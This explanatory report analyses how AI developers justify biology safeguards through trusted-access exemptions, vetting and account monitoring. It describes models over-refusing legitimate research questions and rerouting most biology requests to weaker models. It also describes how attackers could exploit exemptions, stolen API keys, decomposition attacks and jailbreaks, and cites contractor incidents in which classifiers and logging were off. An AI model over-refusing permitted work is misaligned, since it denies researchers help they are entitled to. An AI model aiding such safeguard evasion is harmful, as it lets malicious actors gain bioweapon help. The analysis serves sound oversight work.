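# Trusted access programs and account controls in AI developers' claims that their biology safeguards are sufficient

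## What are trusted access and account controls, and why do developers count them as safeguards?

AI developers limit the misuse of their models partly by shaping what a model will answer and partly by controlling who may use it. Trusted access programs and account controls do the second. A trusted access program gives vetted users a model with looser safeguards or greater capability than the public gets. Account controls are the checks and penalties a developer applies to a customer's account, from verifying a name to closing the account after misuse. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind all vet users for advanced capabilities and monitor account activity, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report of September 2026.

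Such controls are hard to apply to biology because much of its research is dual-use, meaning that the methods or results of legitimate work could also be used to cause harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the newspaper that the same information is behind bioweapons, antidotes and vaccines. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that a model could help people with minimal expertise recreate a known threat, or help skilled people who want to build a weapon.

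How much today's models add to either danger is unsettled. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in the same newspaper report that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is only a small step toward an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, weaponize it and release it. Nobody can test that whole process in an experiment, so developers act on partial evidence and write down in advance what they will do if that evidence becomes worrying enough.

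### Capability thresholds and what they trigger

A developer does this in its safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an announcement of the policy's 2026 rewrite, describes the founding principle as an if-then commitment to apply stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability. That level is called the capability threshold.

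OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a biology threshold for public release called High. A model reaches it when it can meaningfully help "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with 2021 tools. A higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

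Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets similar thresholds. The one for known weapons covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The one for novel weapons covers models that a well-resourced team could use instead of recruiting one of a few hundred specialists.

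Deciding whether a model has reached a given capability level takes judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" on each automated test and weighs the results together. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model OpenAI released on October 30, 2026, scored 85.0% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, against an indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to estimate the ability that safety training may hide. With that adjustment, the model exceeded the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it in the High class.

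When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must meet added requirements. OpenAI, for example, must protect a High model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. Anthropic adopted its own stricter package, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before establishing that the model needed it. Anthropic explained at the time that the package relies on real-time classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also includes offline monitoring, which reviews stored requests and answers for misuse that the classifiers missed. Both mainly target universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards for most questions in a domain and so let an attacker extract a long chain of instructions instead of a single fact.

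Anthropic's 2026 policy lists the safeguards the company will keep in place for models of this kind. Along with classifiers, bug bounties and threat intelligence, the list includes "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards." This item looks odd at first on a list of safeguards, because an exemption conditionally removes some or all biology safeguards for one approved user, team or project.

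### How a developer claims that its safeguards are enough

A sufficiency claim is a developer's published statement that its safeguards are strong enough to deploy a model of a given capability. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be held to a standard of making a strong argument that using or stealing a model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but declines to guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

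The public mostly sees such claims in system cards, the reports on capabilities, tests and safeguards that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's recent *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section called "Trust-based access" under the heading "Safeguards". A safeguards report is a separate document in which the developer argues that a model's safeguards meet the framework's standard. OpenAI's version matches each way severe harm could occur to the safeguards against it, details how well they work, assesses the remaining risk and notes the limits of the information. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. OpenAI promises outsiders information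 about the safeguards, which it may summarize or redact.

Anthropic published a safeguards report alongside its ASL-3 decision in 2025. Its current policy adds Risk Reports, which cover the risks of its models together. Anthropic also aims to have external reviewers examine the Risk Reports.

Both frameworks are changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the 2025 wording may not last. OpenAI has so far kept the idea of sufficiency. In its November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes judging at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access", so the test includes who can use the model.

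### One researcher and three controls

When a virology postdoc opens an ordinary account with one of these developers, the developer may run an identity check on her, often called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. The term comes from banking, where regulators developed such checks to combat money laundering and terrorist financing (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). The check ties the account to a person, so the developer can trace misuse and recognize someone it has already banned, but it does not change what the model will tell her.

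She then asks which features of a viral surface protein human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so might somebody who wants a virus to evade immunity. A real-time classifier flags the question and the model declines, or a less capable model answers in its place. (In September 2026 Anthropic's leading model, Fable, handed most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8.)

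Such blocks do affect honest researchers. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about how the compound saponin acts on mammalian cell membranes in the preparation of clinical samples. The older Opus 5 answered it, as did four models whose weights anyone can download. This was one question on one day, and the post adds that the sensitivity of Claude's safeguards fluctuates even within the same release.

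If the postdoc keeps rewording her question to get past the classifier, she may trigger account enforcement, which covers warnings, restrictions, bans and referrals to the authorities. These measures apply to her account, whereas a block stops a single answer. A ban cuts off her access to the service only if she cannot return under another name, so enforcement relies on the identity check.

She could instead apply for an exemption, often through her institute. The developer vets applicants before granting exemptions, and checks much more than their identity. For GPT-Rosalind-6, an organization has to show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use, internal governance and control over who gets access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that developers can rely on the protocols pharmaceutical companies already follow when they handle dangerous material, which would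 make customers responsible for part of the safeguard.

Once the developer approves her, she uses a model that refuses less. Comparing GPT-Rosalind-6 with OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, gives an idea of how much less, because the two have the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's behavior). Infobae reports that on the biorisk knowledge test, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. With refusals no longer counted as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and Astra got 63.3%. OpenAI says the approved version still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

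After approval, the developer keeps monitoring her account, ideally more closely than before. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that, in cybersecurity, most users get a model that blocks dual-use requests, while trusted researchers get more access in exchange for stricter login checks and more detailed logs. Offline monitoring isn't possible under zero data retention, because the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests and the model's answers.

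All of these steps also depend on the developer running the model on servers it controls. Guerra says a company can no longer enforce safety controls once it releases a model's weights, and her team found that removing the safeguards from such models was trivial and cheap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review mainly of specialized biological models, calls access control the most consequential layer because it determines whether anyone can enforce the layers after it.

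### Adding a barrier and removing one

Identity checks and bans add a barrier, while exemptions for vetted users remove one. If forged documents pass an identity check, the classifier is still in place, and the public is no worse off than without the check, provided the developer has not relaxed another safeguard because of it. If an impostor passes the vetting for an exemption, they get a model that refuses less than the one on general sale, and in that respect the program has done harm.

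Anthropic's non-binding plan of October 2024, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), lists access controls as the first of four layers of defense. When a partner's work requires changes to the standard safeguards, vetting is to serve as a "compensating control," based on the partner's overall trustworthiness and the beneficial nature of the use. By using that term, Anthropic acknowledged that such changes remove some protection and that vetting has to make up for it.

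The added risk that developers must offset grows with the size of a trusted access program. That risk is roughly the chance that an approved user is malicious or loses control of the account, times the chance that monitoring misses the misuse, times the harm that the extra help makes possible. If, hypothetically, each approved organization had a one-in-10,000 chance of harboring a would-be attacker, the chance that at least one did would be about 0.1% among ten organizations and nearly 10% among a thousand, even with equally good vetting. A claim that safeguards are sufficient is therefore incomplete if it omits the number of exemptions.

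A developer can test its barriers by hiring people to open fake accounts or break the classifier and counting how often they succeed. Vetting is also harder to test this way, because real attackers are rare among applicants and an approved user's intentions can change later. OpenAI's framework lists three claims a developer can make about malicious users, each with examples of safeguards and ways to measure them.

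| Claim | What the developer asserts | Examples of safeguards | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Refusal training, resistance to jailbreaks | Attack exercises, jailbreak bounties, counts of jailbreaks found in use |
| Usage monitoring | Monitors stop or catch misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Automated detection, human review, bans, contact with law enforcement | Detection accuracy, response times, testers' success in creating undetected accounts |
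| Trust-based access | The people who get access will not use it for severe harm | Identity checks, trusted customer relationships, special usage policies | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse |

OpenAI calls these lists illustrative, so it may have other measures beyond the short entry at the bottom right. Still, the only measure it gives for trust is to let people in gradually and watch for abuse. Finding no abuse among approved users shows that they are trustworthy only if the monitoring would have caught it, so the evidence for trust depends on the evidence for monitoring.

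OpenAI's framework allows a route to severe harm to count as addressed when "one or more" of the three claims covers it, so trust-based access alone could be enough. In the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum, however, OpenAI lists model behavior and system safeguards alongside trust-based access.

Exemptions can still reasonably count as safeguards, depending on what they are compared with. GPT-Rosalind-6 is less restricted than the general model, but limiting it to approved organizations is a strong barrier compared with selling it to everyone. A program for researchers may also make strict defaults easier to sustain, since a developer with no way to exempt virologists would face steady pressure to relax the classifier for all its customers. It is hard for anyone outside the company to know whether the developer would have given in.

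### Why it matters who is asking

Developers take on this burden mainly because a classifier may not be able to tell good requests from bad ones by reading them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that this is often the case in biology, where the harm from many requests depends on who is asking and why. His example is the postdoc's question about surface proteins. A system that sees only the text has to treat her and an attacker who asks the same question alike, so it will refuse some legitimate users (over-refusal) or help some dangerous ones (under-refusal).

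Under-refusal allows what Wybitul calls decomposition attacks. An attacker who wants to know how to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection breaks the project into ordinary questions, each of which a student might ask, and puts the answers together himself. Better resistance to jailbreaks does not help much, since he can get each question answered without a jailbreak.

Models respond to a user's stated purpose and to the course of a conversation, but someone lying about their purpose can type the same things a virologist would. Wybitul concludes that the missing context has to come from outside the conversation, through identity documents, institutional affiliation or government certification. In his scheme, the system refuses grey-zone requests by default and answers particular categories of them for users with the right credentials.

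Wybitul argues that trusted access strictly improves on over-refusals, because if the developer demands verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users gain an option and lose nothing. Fixing under-refusals burdens users more, because they must verify themselves for answers they used to get freely. He estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused in published tests. That estimate measures inconvenience to users. His safety argument assumes that developers can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, and he does not test this assumption.

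That premise is the weak point, because a credential is evidence of training and employment, and a trained insider with bad intentions has both. Wybitul himself notes that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and that researchers in countries without the relevant certificates could be shut out. Some harmful knowledge may also be hard to separate from the knowledge that harmless work requires.

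Others who accept the argument would still limit what verified users can get. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions models should refuse, recommends opening some sensitive content to verified scientists with institutional oversight. It also recommends that models withhold another class of content from practically everyone, and keep limits on the most dangerous agents even for verified researchers. In July 2026 it judged that nobody had yet systematically deployed verification by institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity, although OpenAI had by then offered its first Rosalind model to selected companies for about three months.

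When a developer's claim that its safeguards are sufficient relies on controls over people, the claim depends on how the developer runs its programs. The relevant facts are what applicants must show and who checks it; who decides on exemptions, which safeguards are removed, for how many users and for how long; and how often the developer takes enforcement action, against how many accounts and on what grounds.

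## How did Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report justify exempting trusted users?

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic argued that the model's protections met the standard in its safety framework. Those protections relied mainly on real-time classifiers. Some customers would use the model without the classifiers, so Anthropic also had to explain why that was acceptable.

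Anthropic had written its standard down in advance, and its report listed the ways an attacker might get around its defenses and gave a reason for thinking each one unlikely. Readers can therefore compare the report with that standard.

### The criterion for trusted users

To release a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria showing that the model was robust to persistent attempts at misuse. One of them concerned trusted users. Anthropic (2024), an edition of the policy whose text on this point was still in force in May 2025, required the company to establish criteria for when it may share a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and to demonstrate that an alternative set of controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance." The policy suggests that these controls might include user vetting, secure access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response.

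Writing criteria is much easier than demonstrating equivalence, which requires comparing the protection the public gets when a model is behind classifiers with the protection that remains when a vetted customer uses the same model without them. The policy does not define a common measure for the two. A natural reading is that an attacker should be no more likely to get sustained help through the exemption program than through the ordinary product.

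Under the same policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the company has met the criteria.

### What Anthropic published about vetting

In the safeguards report's two-sentence section on "Access Controls", Anthropic explains that it lets some users work without the classifiers' restrictions when their legitimate business needs require it, and that it vets these users manually. The executive summary adds that the vetting examines whether the organization is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies, and how it handles information security. An appendix matches each of the seven criteria to the evidence for it, and for trusted users it lists only the "Access Controls" section.

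A companion document, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes exemptions for organizations that Anthropic already has a relationship with. Anthropic first checks their legitimacy, basic security measures and record of following its usage policy. The exemptions are "targeted," meaning they switch off certain classifier actions. Anthropic keeps monitoring the users and reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on if it sees signs of misuse or of work outside the agreed scope.

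Anthropic concludes in the companion that this approach meets the goal of establishing criteria, which is the first half of what the policy required. Neither document compares the controls on exempt users with the classifiers to argue that the two provide equal assurance.

The published criteria are also closer to a list of topics than to rules that would lead two reviewers to the same decision. Suppose a large drug company with an antibody program applies, and so does a two-year-old startup with four employees that modifies viruses to deliver gene therapies. Both are legitimate businesses and might pass a security questionnaire. The 2025 documents don't indicate whether the startup would get an exemption, or whether its riskier work would count against it.

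Anthropic disclosed in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, that in November 2025 it had added criteria for judging whether an organization's activities or its intended use of Claude could substantially increase the risk of harm. This suggests that the process described in May 2025 had no formal criteria on that question.

### The argument that misuse of an exemption is unlikely

The safeguards report comes closest to an equivalence argument later on, when Anthropic goes through seven "threat variants," or ways an attacker might get persistent help from the model. Anthropic considers the most likely variant to be a universal jailbreak that anyone can find by searching the internet. In threat variant 4, an attacker exploits the exemption for trusted users, either by getting approved or by taking advantage of a customer who already is, for instance by stealing the customer's API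 key (the secret code that lets a customer's software use the model).

Anthropic judges this "unlikely" overall. It argues that the vetting process creates significant obstacles, supported by monitoring of trusted customers' activity, monitoring for leaked keys, and security requirements for these customers. Each of these steps is plausible, but there is little public evidence for them.

Vetting mainly obstructs an attacker who applies in his own name. ASL-3 is aimed at people with basic technical backgrounds, and such a person, acting alone, would struggle to pass as an established corporate customer, so there is good reason to expect few impostors. But Anthropic did not publish how many applications it received or refused, and it reported no test of whether a fake organization could get approved. Vetting an organization also does little to stop an attacker who already works there. That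 gap was wider in May 2025 than it is now because, as Anthropic later explained, until that November it exempted large organizations as a whole instead of only the employees who needed exemptions.

Usage monitoring should help against both impostors and thieves. In its broader threat model, Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives a monitor many chances to detect him. In a hypothetical example, a monitor with a 5% chance of catching any one dangerous request would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50, provided that the chances are independent.

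A monitor's chances of catching each of an attacker's questions probably aren't independent. If the questions resemble the company's ordinary work, a monitor that misses the first will tend to miss the others too. Exempt accounts are especially prone to this problem, since their owners asked for exemptions because their ordinary work sets off the classifiers. The safeguards report gives no detection rate for trusted customers and does not describe who reviews their usage or how quickly. Its section on offline monitoring covers finding jailbreaks and measuring how often they appear, not reviewing trusted customers' usage. By February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found it actionable enough to prioritize. The document reporting this change again cited ongoing monitoring of trusted customers as a protection, without explaining how it differs from offline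 monitoring.

Anthropic pays outside vendors to look for reports of leaked keys, and in particular for markets that sell keys from organizations with exemptions. This could catch a thief who sells a key but would probably miss one who uses it himself. The monitoring is also the only method Anthropic names for checking over time whether its access controls still suffice, so a failure in the vetting could go unnoticed. The security requirements should make theft harder, but the public documents disclose little about them beyond the phrase "basic security measures."

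An attacker who gets into an exempt account gains a lot. The exemption removes the classifiers but presumably leaves the model's trained refusals of harmful requests in place. However, Anthropic says in the same report that many widely known jailbreaks defeat trained refusals in most models that lack classifiers. It also says that if its output classifiers went down and harmful answers got through, the situation would be somewhat like a period when universal jailbreaks are available, but worse. An exempt account is in a similar condition for as long as the exemption lasts.

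### Exemptions as a reason not to look for jailbreaks

Anthropic also uses exemptions to support its main argument, which concerns publicly available jailbreaks. Its classifiers block a fairly narrow set of topics, so they affect few people, and legitimate users who are affected can apply for an exception. Anthropic therefore expects the incentive to find jailbreaks to be "somewhat limited."

The report's reasoning is sensible. A virologist who is blocked by the safeguards and has no official way to get access may look for a workaround, and if she posts it, anyone can use it. An exemption gives her less reason to look for one.

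Anthropic gives no evidence that blocked scientists were a significant source of jailbreaks, or that they applied for exemptions, so the size of the effect on jailbreaking is unknown. Strict vetting also limits the benefit. A scientist at a small laboratory with no existing relationship to Anthropic did not fit the description of an eligible customer in 2025, so she had as much incentive as before to look for a way around the classifier. Making exemptions easier to get would reduce that incentive, but it would also let in more people whom Anthropic knows less well. And many people look for jailbreaks out of curiosity or for status or a bounty, and an exemption gives them no reason to stop.

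### How the evidence for the classifiers compares

Anthropic gave much more evidence for its classifiers. In a public challenge, it asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the system. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. In a previous study with 405 invited participants and more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions.

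Anthropic acknowledges that these results come from earlier classifiers. The ones it deployed were smaller and tuned to interrupt fewer legitimate requests, which may make them less robust. They also initially covered biological weapons, where the questions could be easier or harder to jailbreak. To address these differences, Anthropic ran automated attacks on the release version, which blocked 99.7% of 10,000 test items made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions.

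From this and from its plans for fixing weaknesses, Anthropic estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. The estimate is a judgment with no published calculation, but it is specific enough to test. Nine months later, Anthropic reported that it knew of no such jailbreak being publicly available in the preceding six months or more, but that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks its own testers found in private.

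There was no comparable number to revisit for exemptions. In February 2026 Anthropic repeated the 2025 paragraph almost word for word, but changed "unlikely" to "unlikely, though not implausible," and added that it expected to grant more exemptions over time. It did not report whether anyone had tried to exploit an exemption.

One experiment in the safeguards report is more relevant to exempting trusted users than Anthropic makes clear. Anthropic gave 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert. Graders with biosecurity experience scored the plans. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the group using the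 model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

Anthropic took this as evidence that the jailbreak badly degraded the model's help, but cautioned that the result may not hold for other jailbreaks. The groups were small, and the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems. Still, the result suggests that a stolen exemption would help a novice more than the jailbreak did, because an exempt user gets something closer to the unguarded model, with no classifier degrading the answers.

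### How the number of exemptions changes the odds

The risk of a compromise grows with the number of exempt organizations. If each of *n* organizations independently has a yearly chance *p* of a compromise, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values of *p* and *n* in this table are invented.

| Yearly chance of compromise per organization (invented) | 10 organizations | 100 organizations | 1,000 organizations |
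|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

If each organization has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, which most people would call unlikely, a program of 100 organizations has a 9.5% chance of at least one compromise that year, and a program of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Someone who calls misuse of exemptions "unlikely" could mean any of these probabilities.

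The table assumes that compromises are independent. If one weakness in the vetting let in several impostors, or one breach at a software supplier exposed many customers' keys, compromises would come in clusters. For the same average rate, the chance of at least one in a given year would then be lower than in the table, and the chance of several at once would be higher. The average would still be one per year for 1,000 organizations that each have a 0.1% annual chance of compromise.

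A compromise is also unlikely to lead to an attack, since most people who steal API keys probably want free computing. If monitoring stopped nine out of ten compromises before the intruder got useful help, the 63% in the example would fall to 9.5%. Monitoring that effective would reduce the risk about as much as making the program ten times smaller, but Anthropic has published no measurement of how well its monitoring works.

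Anthropic also did not publish either input to the formula in May 2025. It partly disclosed one in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it reported that a single life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, that a few hundred other users had them, and that a separate product for US government staff with security clearances needed no classifiers. It did not give the number of organizations or any rate of compromise.

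The number of users matters as well as the number of organizations. If each of 10,000 people at one company had a one-in-100,000 chance per year (again an invented figure) of misusing access or losing control of it, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year would be about 9.5%. Counting by organization would treat all 10,000 as a single customer. The number of users may well grow, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* promises trusted access to frontier biology capabilities.

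### What Anthropic withheld

The public safeguards report is a redacted version. Anthropic says the internal one has more detail on proprietary information, matters that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. The public version omits details of the threat models and, for confidentiality, the documentation of how Anthropic meets the criteria when its models run on a partner's systems. Anthropic also says in the companion document that describing the threats it worries about most could inadvertently encourage attempts at misuse.

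These are good reasons to keep some details secret. Applicants could deceive reviewers more easily if they knew exactly which documents the reviewers check and which answers raise suspicion, and users could evade monitoring more easily if they knew which signals the monitors look for. The case for secrecy is much weaker for totals, such as how many organizations applied, how many Anthropic refused, and how many exemptions it later withdrew. These figures would be of little use to an attacker, and Anthropic did publish numbers of exempt users in 2026, although it redacted other details about exemptions on public safety grounds.

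Anthropic promised in its policy to publish key materials about the evaluation and deployment of its models, and specified in one edition that it would remove sensitive information. In the edition in force in May 2025, one stated purpose of publishing is "to enable examination of our actions" (Anthropic). Outsiders can examine the classifier results to some degree because Anthropic describes the tests and their flaws, but for exemptions they can examine only the type of control.

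The internal version may contain a full demonstration of equivalence. Anthropic has sometimes shown reviewers more than it publishes. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, non-public material on a different part of the February 2026 Risk Report. METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion in that part.

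### Whether "significant obstacles" are enough

Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by saying that it never promised numbers. In the safeguards report, it interprets the ASL-3 standard as largely qualitative. On this reading, it has to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals build and use a weapon, and then put significant obstacles in those paths. The company argues that nobody can estimate the risk from solid real-world statistics. It adds that the policy allows for some failures, because it calls for monitoring and rapid fixes, and that stricter readings would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits.

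Would-be attackers among approved customers are so rare that even a complete record would leave the compromise rate uncertain, which is a strong reply to anyone who demands a precise figure. If 100 exempt organizations went a full year without a known compromise, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3% per organization at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound assumes Anthropic would have detected every compromise.

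A good qualitative argument, better than the one Anthropic gave, also suggests that exemptions add little risk. The company expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on up to 10% to 20% of days, and an attacker who only has to wait for one has little reason to infiltrate a drug company. If the comparison is with an ordinary product that is open to attack that often, a small number of well-chosen exemptions could plausibly meet the standard of equivalence.

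This case is weakened by the difference in what the two routes give an attacker. Anthropic's threat model concerns sustained help over weeks or months. For that purpose, a public jailbreak that works for a few days and degrades the answers is a poor substitute for a stolen key that works every day without degrading them. Also, if jailbreaks are rarer than Anthropic expected, as its 2026 account suggests, the ordinary product is safer, and trusted access must be safer too to count as "equivalent".

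Even under a qualitative standard, Anthropic's policy called for comparing how hard the exemptions were to exploit with how hard the classifiers were to break, and Anthropic could have made that comparison in words. The 2025 documents give reasonable grounds to believe that an attacker would find an exemption hard to exploit, but they do not show that this was as hard as breaking the classifiers.

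### A population the argument left out

None of the seven threat variants covered the contractors who were using Anthropic's models without classifiers. Anthropic disclosed this access in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

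The episode with these contractors shows how the compensating controls can disappear along with the classifiers. A single internal flag turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic, and Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. It screened them with another Claude model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Almost all of these came from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The episode does not show that the vetting of approved customers failed, because the contractors were not trusted users in the policy's sense.

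Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that similar problems it does not know about are more likely to exist. It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low," a revision that rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also describes.

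The Next Web reports a second incident on the same platforms that more closely resembled the stolen-key scenario of 2025. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks with no biology classifiers set to block. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip after the access had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes.

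## How does Anthropic vet life scientists now?

In 2025 Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4 to everyone and switched off classifiers for particular customers. Since June 2026 it has sold its strongest model both as Claude Fable, which is on general sale with strict safeguards, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available only to customers who pass Anthropic's vetting. A biologist who wants to use the company's best model for laboratory research therefore has to pass this vetting.

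### What the public model still won't do

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Flagged requests went to an older model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, identified the older model as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later explained that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

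On August 7 Anthropic released a retrained classifier. Its staff had consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content to allow. The classifier is meant to block clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones, plus a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but similar to those it should block. The update shrank that margin. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products, mostly for everyday health questions, education and clinical work.

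The improvement was probably much smaller than 85% for working scientists. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, gave the same figure for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and so would the postdoc's question about a viral surface protein. (A Financial Times report that month still named Opus 4.8 as the weaker model, but Anthropic was using that for blocked cybersecurity requests.) Anthropic had said in August that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

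Anthropic expects trusted access and better classifiers to close the remaining gap, because harmless and harmful projects can involve the same steps. One of its examples is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone looking for a poison might ask for help with the same step.

In the same post, Anthropic describes sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, a more dangerous adversary than the novices in its 2025 argument. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

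Vetting that is good enough to stop a novice may not stop a government. A state program could set up a real company with a real laboratory, recruit an employee of an approved organization, or steal a login. It also has scientists who know which questions to ask, so it might need far fewer answers than a novice, which would give monitors fewer chances to notice. But a government has much more to lose from being caught, and it can get a lot of help from its own experts. Anthropic has not published an argument that its vetting would stop a state-backed applicant.

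### Who has been able to use Mythos

Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to selected biology researchers and to members of Project Glasswing, its existing access program for cyberdefense organizations. In June, Anthropic suspended access because of a US export-control directive. It restored access for some US organizations after the government approved, according to announcements on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the newest version.

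Mythos 5.1, released in September, was also available only to US organizations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners. Anthropic's November product page for Mythos 5.2 refers to "vetted organizations" but doesn't say whether they must still be US organizations. If they must, a vaccine group in Nairobi or Copenhagen can't get the model, however good its credentials are.

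Restricting access by country makes some sense against state programs because it keeps out organizations that a hostile government controls directly. It does much less against a front company registered in Delaware or a recruited employee. Export controls also serve other purposes, such as keeping valuable technology away from rivals, so the US government's approval of a customer list does not by itself show that anyone assessed the biological risk of each customer.

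The Mythos 5.1 announcement gives an idea of what an approved scientist gains. Anthropic gave the model open-source tools for designing and folding proteins and asked it to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Two outside organizations tested the designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

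On three targets, the designs bound about ten times more tightly than the best entries in competitions run by the company Adaptyv Bio. One target was a surface protein of the Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. According to a footnote, the Nipah comparison covers only designs for the same region of the protein, and a competitor's design for another region was about as good as Anthropic's best. Still, this work could lead to a treatment, and it is molecular design, one of the areas in which Fable hands requests to a weaker model.

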